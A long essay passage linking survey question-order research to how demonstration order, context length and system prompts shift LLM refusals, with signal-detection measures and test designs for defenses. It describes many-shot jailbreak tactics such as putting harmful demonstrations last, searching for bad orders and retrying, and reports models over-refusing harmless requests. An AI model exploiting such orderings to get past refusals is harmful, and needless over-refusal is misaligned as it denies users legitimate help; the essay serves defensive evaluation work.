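In 2002 the pollster David Moore sorted question-order effects by their outcome rather than by explanations such as evenhandedness and contrast. He distinguished cases where two answers move closer together, move apart, both rise or both fall. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) gives the data for Moore's four examples, all from Gallup polls. The percentages exclude people who gave no opinion.

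| Pattern | Questions | Yes when asked first | Yes when asked second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Is Bill Clinton honest? Is Al Gore? | 53%, 76% | 59%, 67% |
| Contrast | Is Newt Gingrich honest? Is Bob Dole? | 48%, 69% | 41%, 71% |
| Additive | Do many white people dislike black people? Do many black people dislike white people? | 42%, 46% | 54%, 56% |
| Subtractive | Should Pete Rose be eligible for baseball's Hall of Fame? Should Joe Jackson? | 66%, 48% | 54%, 36% |

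Clinton and Gore were president and vice president, and people seem to have judged the two by similar standards once both were in mind. Gingrich and Dole also shared a party, yet comparing them made people's judgments of the two differ more. It is hard to predict which of the four patterns a new pair of questions will produce.

Order effects would matter less if they left comparisons intact. The *form-resistant correlation hypothesis* holds that changing the form or order of a question shifts the overall level of the answers but not their relationship to other variables. Stark and colleagues found strong evidence for it across countries. For each of their four questions, they correlated the countries' levels of support when the question came first with the levels when it came second. The correlations ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, so a researcher who only wanted to rank the countries could have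 used either order.

The hypothesis holds across countries because order changed most countries' results by only a few points, while the countries differed from one another by far more. It seems much less reliable for refusal. In Dai and Patel's experiment, rearranging the demonstrations changed the difference between Gemma and Llama by about 16 points, so comparing models under a single arrangement can mislead.

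### A test with no free parameters

Most theories of question order can be adjusted to fit whatever the data turn out to be. Wang and Busemeyer derived a prediction that cannot, called the QQ equality (for "quantum question"). Suppose that some people answer question A and then B, and others answer B and then A. The share who say yes to one question and no to the other should be the same in both groups:

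p(A yes, then B no) + p(A no, then B yes) = p(B yes, then A no) + p(B no, then A yes).

In the Clinton and Gore poll, for example, 4.5% of people who heard the Clinton question first called only Clinton honest and 17.7% called only Gore honest, a total of 22.1% before rounding. Among those who heard the Gore question first, the figures were 2.6% and 19.9%, a total of 22.5%. Gore's honesty rating differed by more than 9 points between the groups, but the share who called only one of the two men honest differed by only 0.3 points.

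The prediction comes from a model that uses the mathematics of quantum theory but not its physics. It represents a person's state of mind as an arrow of length one, ψ, and each possible answer as a direction or a set of directions. The chance of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto that answer's directions. After the person answers, the arrow points along the projection, and the model uses this new arrow for the next question. Answering a question therefore changes the person's state of mind, so the order of the questions matters.

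In Wang and Busemeyer's simplest illustration, 70% of people would call Clinton honest and 96% would call Gore honest if asked about each man first. Each "yes" is represented as a direction, and the two directions are 45 degrees apart, so whatever someone says about the first man, the chance of a yes for the second is 50%. The 26-point gap between the men therefore disappears when each is asked about second. The share of people who call one man honest but not the other is 50% in either order.

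The equality holds in general because of a short piece of algebra. Let P and Q be the matrices that project onto "yes" for questions A and B. When A comes first, the probability of a mixed answer is

‖(1 − Q)Pψ‖² + ‖Q(1 − P)ψ‖² = ‖(P − Q)ψ‖².

Swapping P and Q leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the probability is the same when B comes first.

The baseball questions violate the equality by a wide margin, with mixed answers making up 34.2% in one order and 19.1% in the other. Wang and Busemeyer argue that the model should fail here because the equality holds only if nothing but the previous answer changes a respondent's state of mind, and interviewers told people why each player was banned before asking about him. The argument is reasonable, but they applied it to data that had already been published.

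A year later, *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, by Wang, Solloway and colleagues, gave stronger support. It reports that the equality held in 70 national surveys in the United States and two laboratory experiments. Sixty-six of the surveys came from the Pew Research Center and included every available Pew survey of the previous decade that varied the order of two questions. Across these 66, order effects were significant overall (p = 0.0004), but deviations from the equality were not (p = 0.46). The equality holds almost automatically where order has little effect, so the informative cases are the 17 of the 72 studies with larger order effects, and deviations were small in those as well.

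### Objections to the quantum model

Under the quantum model, if answering B changes a person's state of mind about A, then someone who answers A, then B, then A again should sometimes change their answer to A. Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014), in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, argue that this is implausible for many questions. For example, a person who has just called Clinton honest will say so again after a question about Gore. They prove that neither the standard quantum model nor a common generalization of it can combine such stable answers with order effects. Busemeyer was one of the four people who wrote the paper.

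Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, then ran the experiment, asking 325 people about 12 pairs of issues in the order A, B, A, with answers on a scale from 0 to 100. Answers to A changed between the first and second time, and for the average person the changes had a standard deviation of about 10 points. They changed more when A and B were less closely related, as the model predicts.

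This does not fully answer the objection. The experiment used a fine scale and a memory task to keep people from repeating their earlier answers, and the questions were about what they thought "at this moment". Small shifts on such a scale could come from imprecise memory. According to the model, at most about 10% of people would cross from one side of the scale to the other, so the experiment provides little evidence about yes-or-no answers.

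Fuyama, Khrennikov and Ozawa (2025), in *Quantum-like cognition and decision-making in the light of quantum measurement theory*, accept that the standard model cannot describe both effects and propose a wider class of quantum models that can. These models are more flexible because they can satisfy or violate the QQ equality, but they lose the precise prediction that made the original model impressive. Fuyama and colleagues also note that some data on aesthetic judgments violate the equality.

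Another objection is that the equality doesn't require quantum mathematics. *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* discusses models in which people sometimes repeat their previous choice. In a minimal version, suppose that 50% of people would say yes to A, 70% would say yes to B, and 30% would give mixed answers if the questions didn't influence each other. Now let one person in five, chosen at random, repeat their first answer. Mixed answers fall to 24% in both orders, so the equality holds. When each question comes second, support for A rises to 54% and support for B falls to 66%, which is Moore's consistency pattern. This version cannot produce the other three patterns, but it shows that satisfying the equality doesn't prove that a quantum model is needed.

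Costello and Watts, in *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning*, add a case that the quantum model gets wrong. People's estimates of the chances of two events, A and B, are often biased, but on average they follow a basic law of probability, which says that the chances of A and of B add up to the chance of both plus the chance of at least one. The quantum model predicts that estimates will violate this law whenever the two events show order effects. Costello and Watts explain both the agreement with this law and the QQ equality with ordinary probability, random error and the influence of the first question on the second.

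### The order of evidence

People also weigh facts differently depending on the order in which they learn them. The Psychonomic Society's *Disentangling our inner Schrödinger* describes an experiment by James Yearsley and Jennifer Trueblood in which people estimated a politician's chance of a presidential nomination after learning that the politician had won one primary and lost another. Their estimates were higher when they learned of the win after the loss, which is a recency effect.

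The best-known account of such effects is the *belief-adjustment model* that the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992. A person holds a belief S between 0 and 1 and adjusts it after each item of evidence:

S_k = S_{k−1} + w_k · (s(x_k) − R).

Here s(x_k) is the value of item k, R is the reference point the person judges it against, and w_k is the weight of the adjustment. If the person is estimating a quantity, R is the current belief. If the weight is also constant, the formula becomes the running average used earlier to describe forgetting.

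If the person is instead judging whether a claim is true, R is zero, and evidence counts as positive or negative. Negative evidence has a weight proportional to the current belief, S, and positive evidence has a weight proportional to 1 − S. Negative evidence therefore lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, while positive evidence raises a weak belief more.

Suppose a belief starts at 0.5 and one positive and one negative item each have a strength of 0.5, with both constants of proportionality set to 1. If the positive item comes first, the belief rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375. If the negative item comes first, the belief falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. The final beliefs differ by 0.25, which is the product of the two strengths and would be the same for any starting belief.

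The model also predicts primacy under some conditions. When people give their opinion only once, after a few simple items, they may treat the first item as a starting point and adjust for the rest as a group, which favors the first. Long series also favor primacy, because people tire or become less sensitive to each new item. With complex evidence, people tend to adjust item by item even if they answer only at the end, which favors recency.

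### What corresponds to what in a prompt

The three effects have different counterparts in a prompt, and none of them matches exactly.

| Effect in surveys | Closest counterpart in a prompt | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Order of answer options | Order of the choices in a multiple-choice question | Demonstrations are not choices offered to the model |
| Influence of earlier questions | Earlier turns, including demonstrations | Someone else has often written the earlier answers |
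| Order of evidence | Order of demonstrations | The model answers only once, after all of them |

Holbrook and colleagues' results have little bearing on demonstrations, even though they include the clearest recency effect in the survey literature, because a model that reads 64 demonstrations isn't choosing one of them. The demonstrations work more like earlier questions, since each contains a request and an answer, or like evidence about how the assistant behaves.

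Demonstrations fit the belief-adjustment model fairly well if they are treated as evidence. Each harmful demonstration is a positive item for the belief that this assistant complies, and each benign one is a negative item. If both kinds have the same strength, the version of the model for judging claims also reduces to the running average. If their strengths differ, the model may help explain why OLMo barely responded to benign demonstrations at the start of the prompt but complied less when they came last, because harmful items shrink the effect of any benign ones before them. If each harmful demonstration has a strength of 0.1, for instance, 32 of them would leave only about 3% of the earlier benign ones' effect.

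The length of the prompt fits less well with the recency that three of Dai and Patel's four models showed, because a person who judged 64 items and answered once would lean somewhat toward primacy. But demonstrations of up to 2,000 characters are also complex evidence, which pushes people toward recency, so the belief-adjustment model makes no firm prediction here.

Stark and colleagues' *necessary condition* may be the most useful idea to carry over. Evenhandedness can't produce an order effect when people rate both sides alike. By the same reasoning, the order of harmful and benign demonstrations can't matter much in a model that responds to both in nearly the same way. GPT-OSS-20B was such a model, since its compliance barely depended on the mix of demonstrations. Its stability under reordering may therefore come from responding weakly to demonstrations in general, not from any special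 resistance to order effects. If so, it could still be sensitive to the order of material that does affect it, such as written rules.

The QQ equality does not apply to demonstrations, because it concerns two answers from the respondent. A prewritten demonstration is closer to the information that interviewers read out about the baseball players, and there the equality failed. But an experimenter could test the equality on two real requests by having the model answer A and then B in some conversations, and B and then A in others. If the share of conversations with exactly one refusal were the same in both orders, a simple tendency to repeat the previous decision could explain the order effect. If the shares differed, that tendency alone could not explain it.

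### Is dilution a contrast effect?

In Gemma and Llama, harmless exchanges at the start of the prompt lowered compliance with harmful requests. This looks a little like perceptual contrast. A harmful request may seem more harmful after a series of ordinary ones, just as a medium weight feels heavy after a light one. This is conjecture, because Dai and Patel measured refusals, not how harmful each request appeared to the model.

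Two of their results count against the contrast explanation. Contrast should be weaker when the harmless requests resemble harmful ones, but harmless questions that sounded risky had much the same effect as ordinary conversation. And in the earliest version of OLMo, benign demonstrations *raised* compliance. If contrast is involved at all, its effect must depend on how the model was trained.

Harmful demonstrations cannot show whether a model is judging by contrast or learning from the example, because both explanations predict more compliance. The demonstrations should make the next request look milder, and they also show an assistant complying. The two explanations predict different results when the assistant *refuses* an extreme request and then receives a milder one. The model should then refuse more if it learns from the example and less if it judges by contrast.

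Jordan's tests come close to this. An earlier refusal made Claude Opus 5 more compliant and Gemini 3.1 Pro less compliant. Contrast could explain the Claude result, and learning from the example could explain the Gemini one. People show an effect like Claude's, called the door-in-the-face effect, but psychologists often attribute it to a sense of obligation. Someone who lowers a demand seems to have made a concession, and the other person feels obliged to make one in return. A model trained on human conversation might reproduce that pattern without any change in how harmful the request appears.

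A more direct test would have a model rate the harmfulness of the same request when it appears alone, after harmless exchanges, and after neutral text of the same length. If contrast is at work, the rating should be highest after the harmless exchanges. If the ratings stayed the same while refusals rose, the model would have to have become more ready to refuse.

### Do models show the same order effects as people?

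In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested nine models on survey questions, changing the wording and option order in ways known to affect people's answers. The models generally did not respond as people do, and those trained on human feedback were especially different. Some also reacted to changes that don't significantly affect people, such as typing errors. The models are now old, but the study showed that a model can be sensitive to a prompt's form without having human-like biases.

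Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*, put questions from the World Values Survey to nine newer models. All of them favored the last answer option, to varying degrees. Holbrook and colleagues found a bias in the same direction among people who hear the options. The models, however, received the options as text, and people who read a list tend to favor options near the beginning.

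According to satisficing theory, people favor the last option they hear because each new option interrupts their thoughts about the one before. This can't explain the recency effect in models, because a model processes every option with the same number of computational steps and still has all of them in its context when it answers. The model's similar preference for later options could come from the way attention weighs recent text, or from patterns in the training data.

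Jordan found opposite question-order results for Claude and Gemini, which is a reason not to generalize about models. Results also differ between countries, but Stark and colleagues found no country where the evenhandedness effect was significantly reversed, except possibly Iceland.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Several causes of order effects in people have no counterpart in a model. Respondents get tired, which may be why Holbrook and colleagues found more recency late in long surveys. A model does not tire, so when its behavior changes in a long conversation, the cause must lie in the text or in how the model processes it. Respondents can also be influenced by an interviewer's pauses between options or by a wish to impress the interviewer, but a model has no interviewer.

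Commitment is another difference. People who have just given an opinion may want to stay consistent with it. The replies in a prewritten demonstration are not the model's own, although the chat format labels them as the assistant's. They may or may not affect the model in the same way as replies it had produced. An experimenter could test this by comparing a conversation in which the model refused a request with one in which someone else wrote the same refusal.

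The samples also represent different things. A survey of 1,000 people combines the opinions of many different individuals, so its result describes a population. Each of Dai and Patel's compliance rates comes from a single model, so it describes that model precisely but provides very little evidence about others. In this respect, their four models are more like four of Stark and colleagues' countries than four large groups of respondents, and four is a small number to generalize from.

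A person who answers a question remembers it, so survey researchers can normally observe each respondent in only one order. They see the difference between two group averages and cannot tell whether everyone moved a little or whether large movements in opposite directions mostly canceled out. A model starts fresh each time, so a researcher can tell these cases apart by giving it the same request in every order, as often as necessary. This is a large advantage in practice, because Gao and Gao found that kind of cancellation when they shuffled demonstrations.

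## How to measure whether a defense is stable under reordering

If reordering a prompt makes a model refuse more harmful requests, the model may have become better at recognizing them, or it may just be more likely to refuse requests in general. In the second case, it will also refuse more harmless requests. A test with only harmful requests can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Discriminability and criterion

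Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, compares refusals of harmful and harmless requests to measure separately how well a model tells them apart and how readily it refuses. It assumes that each request gives the model some evidence of harm. Harmful requests give more on average, but the two groups overlap, and the model refuses when the evidence passes a threshold. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the two group averages in standard deviations. The response criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A lower criterion means the model refuses more readily.

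Both come from two rates. H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and F is the share of harmless ones:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Here are three invented prompts:

| Prompt | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
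|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84.1% | 15.9% | 2.0 | 0 |
| B | 93.3% | 30.9% | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| C | 93.3% | 15.9% | 2.5 | −0.25 |

Prompt B cuts compliance with harmful requests from 16% under prompt A to 7%, but it also nearly doubles over-refusal. The model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests no better than before. Prompt C achieves the same reduction without increasing over-refusal, so it raises d′, which measures how well the model distinguishes the two.

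A rate of 0% or 100% would make z infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests, which makes d′ depend on sample size when a model is nearly perfect. A model with no errors scores about 3.6 on 8 harmful and 20 harmless requests, and about 6.0 on 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests. Researchers should therefore compare orders on the same set of requests.

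### What system prompts change

In November 2026, Mohan Gupta and Sandy Tanwisuth applied this analysis to safety instructions in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They wrote 72 system prompts in eight families. Each family had a different priority: answering, refusing, clarifying, relying on evidence, respecting the instruction hierarchy, isolating untrusted sources, giving safe help, or treating harmful text as material to process. Each family also had three levels of clarity. Ten open-weight models received 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt. Three commercial models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received only 28 to 30.

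The model had the largest effect on discriminability, with average d′ ranging from 0.98 to 4.08. Prompt family accounted for 29% of the variation in the criterion that the other factors left unexplained, but only 8% of the corresponding variation in d′. The average criterion fell from 0.553 with the answering prompts to 0.302 with the refusing ones, and it fell for all 13 models. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, that drop would raise refusals from about 74% to 82% for harmful requests and from 4% to 7% for harmless ones.

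Clearer instructions also lowered the criterion, from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.363 for explicit ones with a fallback rule. They had no significant effect on d′, which stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

These estimates describe refusal behavior, and the model may recognize a request as harmful without refusing it. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that models represent harmfulness and refusal in partly different ways. Gupta and Tanwisuth also counted clarifying questions and offers of safe alternatives as non-refusals. A prompt that turned refusals into clarifying questions would therefore make the model look more permissive, even if it gave no harmful replies.

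Evidence from an earlier study is more mixed. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024) examined the internal states of eight 7-billion-parameter models. Harmful and harmless requests were already easy to separate without a safety prompt, and adding one moved both kinds toward refusal, which looks like a change in criterion. But if the paper's percentages for 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests are treated as ordinary rates, one safety prompt also changed d′, raising it from about 2.5 to 3.7 in Orca-2 and lowering it from 4.3 to 3.4 in Llama-2-chat. This calculation is rough, because several rates were at or near zero and the study detected refusals differently for the two kinds of request. Still, a safety prompt may change discriminability in some models even if the average change is small.

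### Does reordering do the same?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published d′ and c for the same prompt material in different orders. Dai and Patel tested only harmful requests, so their gaps of 13 to 35 points could reflect a change in either measure. Chen and colleagues compared three positions for SafeEnd's refusing example but reported over-refusal only for the end position.

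The closest evidence concerns the grammar of requests, not the order of the prompt. In *Mood Matters* (2026), the model refused harmful requests most often when they were commands (100%) or statements (98%). It also refused harmless requests most often in those two forms (25% and 30%, respectively), so the effect resembles a shift in criterion.

The system-prompt result may not hold for demonstrations. An instruction to put safety first applies to every request, while an example of answering a harmful request is mainly relevant to other harmful requests. Moving such examples closer to the current request could make the model treat harmful requests more like ordinary ones, which would lower d′.

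Testing harmless requests in both orders could show whether reordering shifts only the model's criterion for refusing or also reduces d′, its ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose a model complies with 25% of harmful requests in one order and 60% in another, and refuses 5% of harmless requests in the stricter order. If only the criterion differs, the model should refuse about 0.5% of harmless requests in the looser order. If it still refuses 5%, d′ has dropped from 2.3 to 1.4. With 250 harmless requests, these rates correspond to about 1 and 12 false refusals. The test should use harmless requests that sound risky, because very easy ones would produce almost no refusals in either order.

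The harmless requests should also come after the same demonstrations as the harmful ones. Over-refusal in an otherwise empty chat is weak evidence of how the model treats a harmless question at the end of an attacker's prompt.

### Four measures of stability

A stability test needs to show how much outcomes vary as well as what they are on average. Let y_ij be 1 if the model complies with harmful request i under order j, and 0 if it refuses. With n requests, the compliance rate under order j is

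r_j = (1/n) · Σ_i y_ij.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Mean rate | Average of r_j over the orders tested |
| Spread | Standard deviation of r_j, or highest r_j minus lowest |
| Worst order found | Highest r_j |
| Flip share | Share of requests that the model refuses in some orders and answers in others |

The same measures apply to over-refusal, with harmless requests and refusals in place of harmful requests and compliance.

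The first three measures can look reassuring even when individual outcomes change from order to order. For example, with 100 harmful requests and ten orders, the model might answer ten requests in each order, but a different ten each time. The mean is 10%, the spread is zero, and the worst order is no worse than the others. Yet the model answers all 100 requests in some order, so the flip share is 100%. Even with two orders, each with a compliance rate of 20%, anywhere from none to 40% of requests could flip.

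Someone who wants an answer to one particular request needs only an order that works for that request. *PEARL* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) therefore searched for the worst order separately for each test question. The paper tested Llama-3-8B with two to six demonstrations on two ordinary language tasks, using 100 questions per task. Adding demonstrations generally improved average performance but could make worst-case performance worse. The worst order cut the score by at least half on more than 50% of the questions in one task and more than 80% in the other.

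Averages can hide similar reversals within a conversation. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a test of agents that use tools, GPT-4o first refused in 57% of adversarial runs but later took unsafe actions in more than a quarter of those runs. Claude Opus 4.6 first refused in 76% and later took unsafe actions in 8% of those. A multi-turn stability test should therefore score the whole conversation, not just the first refusal.

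### Order, chance and the judge

A request can also flip when the order stays the same, because models usually choose each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received different labels across the 20 runs.

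At temperature 1.0, 13% to 24% of requests flipped across the five seeds. At temperature 0, where a model should always choose the most likely token, 5% to 12% still flipped. Small numerical differences on the GPUs probably caused some of these flips, and errors by the judge model caused others. Larsen's labels included partial compliance, so some flips were between a refusal and a partial answer. Counting partial answers as refusals lowered the average flip rate from 24.9% to 11.4%.

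To isolate the effect of order, an experimenter should run each order several times and make two comparisons. *Within-order disagreement* is the chance that two runs of the same request in the same order have different outcomes. *Between-order disagreement* is the same chance for two runs whose orders are drawn independently at random. If p is the probability of compliance with a request under a given order, then

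between-order disagreement − within-order disagreement = 2 · Var(p),

where Var(p) is the variance of that probability across orders.

Suppose a model answers one request half the time in every order. The outcomes of two runs then differ 50% of the time, whether or not the order changes. The model answers another request 20% of the time in half of the orders and 80% in the rest. For this request, the outcomes of two runs differ 32% of the time within an order and 50% between orders. Both requests have an average compliance rate of 50%, and the outcome would flip often for both, but order affects only the second.

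Temperature should stay fixed throughout. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found that changing it altered both discriminability and criterion when models answered factual questions.

The judge needs a separate check because it can label identical replies differently. At temperature 0, Qwen2.5-7B gave the same reply all five times to 154 requests, and Larsen's judge gave inconsistent labels for 9 of those requests. For Llama-3.1-8B, it did so for only 1 of 643 such requests. Random errors like these affect repeated and reordered runs alike, so comparing disagreement across reordered runs with disagreement across repeated runs largely removes their effect.

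Judge errors that depend on the order are more serious than those that don't. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing only the style of replies could raise a judge's miss rate on harmful replies by up to 24 percentage points. Reordering demonstrations could also change the style of a model's replies. Suppose 40% of replies are harmful under each of two orders, but the judge misses 5% of the harmful ones under the first and 29% under the second. The measured rates would be 38% and about 28%, a difference of nearly ten points caused entirely by the judge's errors.

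A judge can also label replies consistently but incorrectly. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026), small judge models agreed with a frontier model on nearly four fifths of replies, yet underreported successful jailbreaks more than twentyfold because they labeled compliant replies as evasive. The paper recommends publishing how often the judge assigns each label, which makes a missing category easy to spot. For a stronger check, people can label an equal number of replies from each order without knowing which order produced them. In the system-prompt study, one human rater agreed with the automated label on 72 of 105 replies, but on only 5 of the 27 that the rater considered safe help.

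### How many orders to try

Eight demonstrations have 8! = 40,320 possible orders. Testing all of them on hundreds of requests would take a lot of computation, so researchers usually test a random sample.

The chance that one random order is *not* among the worst 1% is 0.99. For n random orders, the chance that none of them is among the worst 1% is 0.99ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, n must satisfy

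0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1.

An experimenter therefore needs about 299 random orders. The ten orders that Li and colleagues used to measure order sensitivity had only a 10% chance of including one of the worst 1%. The 128 they used to search for good orders had a 72% chance. The required number is nearly the same for any large set of orders, so 299 would also be enough for 64 demonstrations.

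A search can include a bad order without identifying it, because measured compliance rates vary by chance. If every order had a true compliance rate of 20% and the experimenter tested each on a separate set of 500 requests, the highest of 299 measured rates would still be around 25%. The experimenter should therefore retest the worst few orders on requests not used in the search.

### Orders that an opponent chooses

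Randomly sampling orders can estimate how often a defense will fail when the order is chosen without regard to safety. It's a reasonable test for a developer whose software shuffles the demonstrations. It's much less useful against someone who picks the order deliberately, because that person needs only one order that makes the defense fail, and a random sample can miss it if such orders are rare.

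For example, with 32 harmful and 32 benign demonstrations, 299 random orders would almost certainly not include one that puts every harmful demonstration last, but an attacker who knows about the recency effect can construct one immediately.

An attacker can also learn to find harmful orders. *PEARL* trained a small network to propose them, and its success rate was close to that of trying every order. The tests used ordinary tasks, so the result doesn't establish how well the method would work against refusal.

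Repeated attempts help the attacker as well. If a model answers a harmful request 10% of the time in a given order, five independent attempts have a 41% chance of getting at least one answer. A stability test should therefore include deliberately extreme orders, search for bad ones, and report success over several attempts. Even then, the success rate under the worst order found is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

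### A minimal test

The test should vary demonstration order, the position of the safety text and the length of the context together.

| Factor | Minimum to test |
|---|---|
| Demonstration order | Harmful demonstrations first, last, in the middle and alternating, plus four random orders |
| Position of safety text | Before the request, after it, and on both sides |
| Context length | No filler, a typical conversation length, and the longest context the product allows |
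| Requests | 300 harmful and 300 harmless but risky-sounding |
| Repeats | Three per request and condition |

These numbers are a suggestion, not an established standard. If the defense consists of demonstrations of refusals, the experimenter should move those through the same positions. The design has 72 conditions and needs 129,600 replies, a large number but far fewer than the 2.4 million-plus that Gupta and Tanwisuth collected. A search of 299 random orders with 100 harmful requests, at one position and length, would add 29,900 replies.

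Three repeats are a compromise between accuracy and the number of runs. At temperature 0, a single run of Llama-3.1-8B matched the most common label over five runs for 98.7% of Larsen's requests. At temperature 1.0, a single run matched it for 90.3% of requests, and three runs matched it for 94.8%.

Everything except the order should stay fixed, including the model version, chat template and judge. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran the same automated attack on Llama-3.1-8B with slightly different settings. The attack's success rate was 77% with Meta's chat template and 85% with Hugging Face's, and it dropped to 47% without a system message. If two conditions accidentally differed in a setting like these, the result could easily be mistaken for an order effect.

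A stability test should vary context length with neutral text and include harmless requests at every length. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to harmful agent tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to either 10% or 40% (the paper gives both figures). But Grok's performance on harmless tasks fell to zero, so fewer refusals did not mean that it was completing more harmful tasks.

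More refusals don't always mean more safety either. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), Claude Haiku's refusal rate on questions that had a false premise but didn't ask for anything harmful rose from 0% to 89.6% as the context grew from about 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. In a safety test with only harmful requests, the same tendency would look like a stronger defense.

Fu and colleagues provide a partial precedent for testing both safety and over-refusal. They measured how a safety system prompt affected harmful replies and also tried it on 100 harmless but sensitive requests at three context lengths. The prompt made all three models safer, but its effect on over-refusal varied by model.

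The results should list both refusal rates, d′ and c for every condition, along with the four stability measures. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which used signal detection to study when agents decline to act, shows how to calculate margins of error by repeatedly resampling the test runs and recalculating the estimates. Between two generations of DeepSeek models, d′ barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.32, while the criterion c rose by 0.27 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.41).

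Testing every order on the same requests makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a new order changes 20 of 300 responses from refusal to compliance and 5 from compliance to refusal, raising the compliance rate from 20% to 25%. The standard error of that 5-point change is about 1.6 points. If each order were tested on its own 300 requests, the standard error would be about 3.4 points, and the same change could easily be due to chance.

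Measuring d′ and c separately also helps a developer decide how to fix a bad order. If only the criterion has moved, stricter wording might restore the original balance between harmful compliance and over-refusal. If d′ has fallen, stricter wording alone can reduce harmful compliance only by making the model refuse more harmless requests than before.

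## Methods that reduce dependence on order

Developers can reduce the effect of order by changing the prompt, combining outputs from several orderings of the prompt, or changing the model. Researchers developed most of these methods for ordinary tasks and have tested only a few on refusal.

| Where it acts | Method | Tested on refusal? | Ordinary tasks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Choosing a good order | No | Classification, math, question answering |
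| Prompt | Repeating safety text near the request | Yes | Math and exam questions |
| Several prompts | Combining outputs | No | Multiple-choice questions |
| Architecture | Encoding examples separately | No | Classification, multiple choice, summarization |
| Training | Permutation-robust training | No | Classification, math, text generation |
| Training | Instruction-hierarchy training | Yes, but not for order | General abilities |
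| Internal state | Interventions at every token | Yes | Knowledge, math, coding, tool use |

### Changing the prompt

A developer can use a development set to choose a good order, as Li and colleagues did. For classification, their method needs at most about 8,000 model replies (32 orders, each tested on 250 questions). The developer runs this search only once, and later requests need no extra computation.

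Searching for a favorable order leaves the model as sensitive to order as before, and the gain can be small. In *Towards Order Fairness*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried two search methods on Llama-3.2-3B after fine-tuning it for each of five tasks. The better method raised accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points and the *consistency rate* by at most 0.7 points. The consistency rate is the average share of eight random orders that give a question's most common answer.

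*Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that methods for reordering examples generally need a fixed set of labels to score. Refusal could meet this condition, with "refuse" and "answer" as the labels. The development set would have to include harmless requests, or the search would favor an order that makes the model refuse everything. The chosen order would apply only to the developer's demonstrations, not to any that an attacker adds later. Good orders don't carry over reliably between models, so the developer would have to repeat the search after each model update.

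Two simpler methods, telling the model to ignore the order of the text and adding more demonstrations, don't reliably reduce order sensitivity. When Chu and colleagues added such an instruction, accuracy changed by less than 0.4 points and consistency by less than 0.3 on every task. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) compared five random orders of the same examples and found that, on reasoning tasks, accuracy varied more between orders as the number of examples grew. Earlier studies had found the opposite on other tasks.

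Repeating safety text near the request is the best-tested prompt method for refusal. Before each reply, the developer's program inserts a short rule or an example of a refusal next to the latest request. It can delete the previous copy so that the prompt doesn't keep growing. SafeEnd, which works this way, cut the attack success rate to about 4% or less in its tests.

This method uses order sensitivity instead of removing it. The same approach works for documents. When Chu and colleagues moved the one relevant document to the beginning of the context, Llama's accuracy on a question-answering test rose by 3.8 points, and moving it to the end helped almost as much. Developers often can't tell which document is relevant, but they always know which text is the safety text. The method fails if someone else can add text after the safety text, or if the model gives more weight to text in another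 position.

### Combining several orders

Another approach is to run the same material in several orders and combine the outputs. Suppose a prompt contains two refusing demonstrations and one complying one, and the model gives the three positions weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The complying demonstration has a weight of 0.2 in first place, 0.3 in second and 0.5 in third. Its average weight over the three arrangements is one third, the same as if position didn't matter.

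Averaging results over every rotation of the demonstration list cancels the effect of position, because each demonstration appears once in each place. This takes n runs for n demonstrations, far fewer than the n! possible orders. But rotation cancels only effects of position. If a refusing example works better directly after a complying one, the average will still depend on which examples were neighbors.

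A majority vote across orders can fail where an average works, because voting ignores how close each decision was. Suppose the probability of refusing a harmful request is 45% in two orders and 95% in a third. The average is about 62%, so a system that refuses when the average is above 50% refuses this request. Under majority voting, the two orders below 50% count as votes to answer, so the system answers by two votes to one.

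Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, tested voting on multiple-choice questions by reordering the answer options. After fine-tuning, Google's Gemma 2B averaged 55.2% accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, but only 23.7% of the questions were answered correctly in all orders. A vote over all the orders scored 58.9%. Voting helps on questions the model usually gets right and hurts on those it usually gets wrong, so the overall gain depends on the proportion of each.

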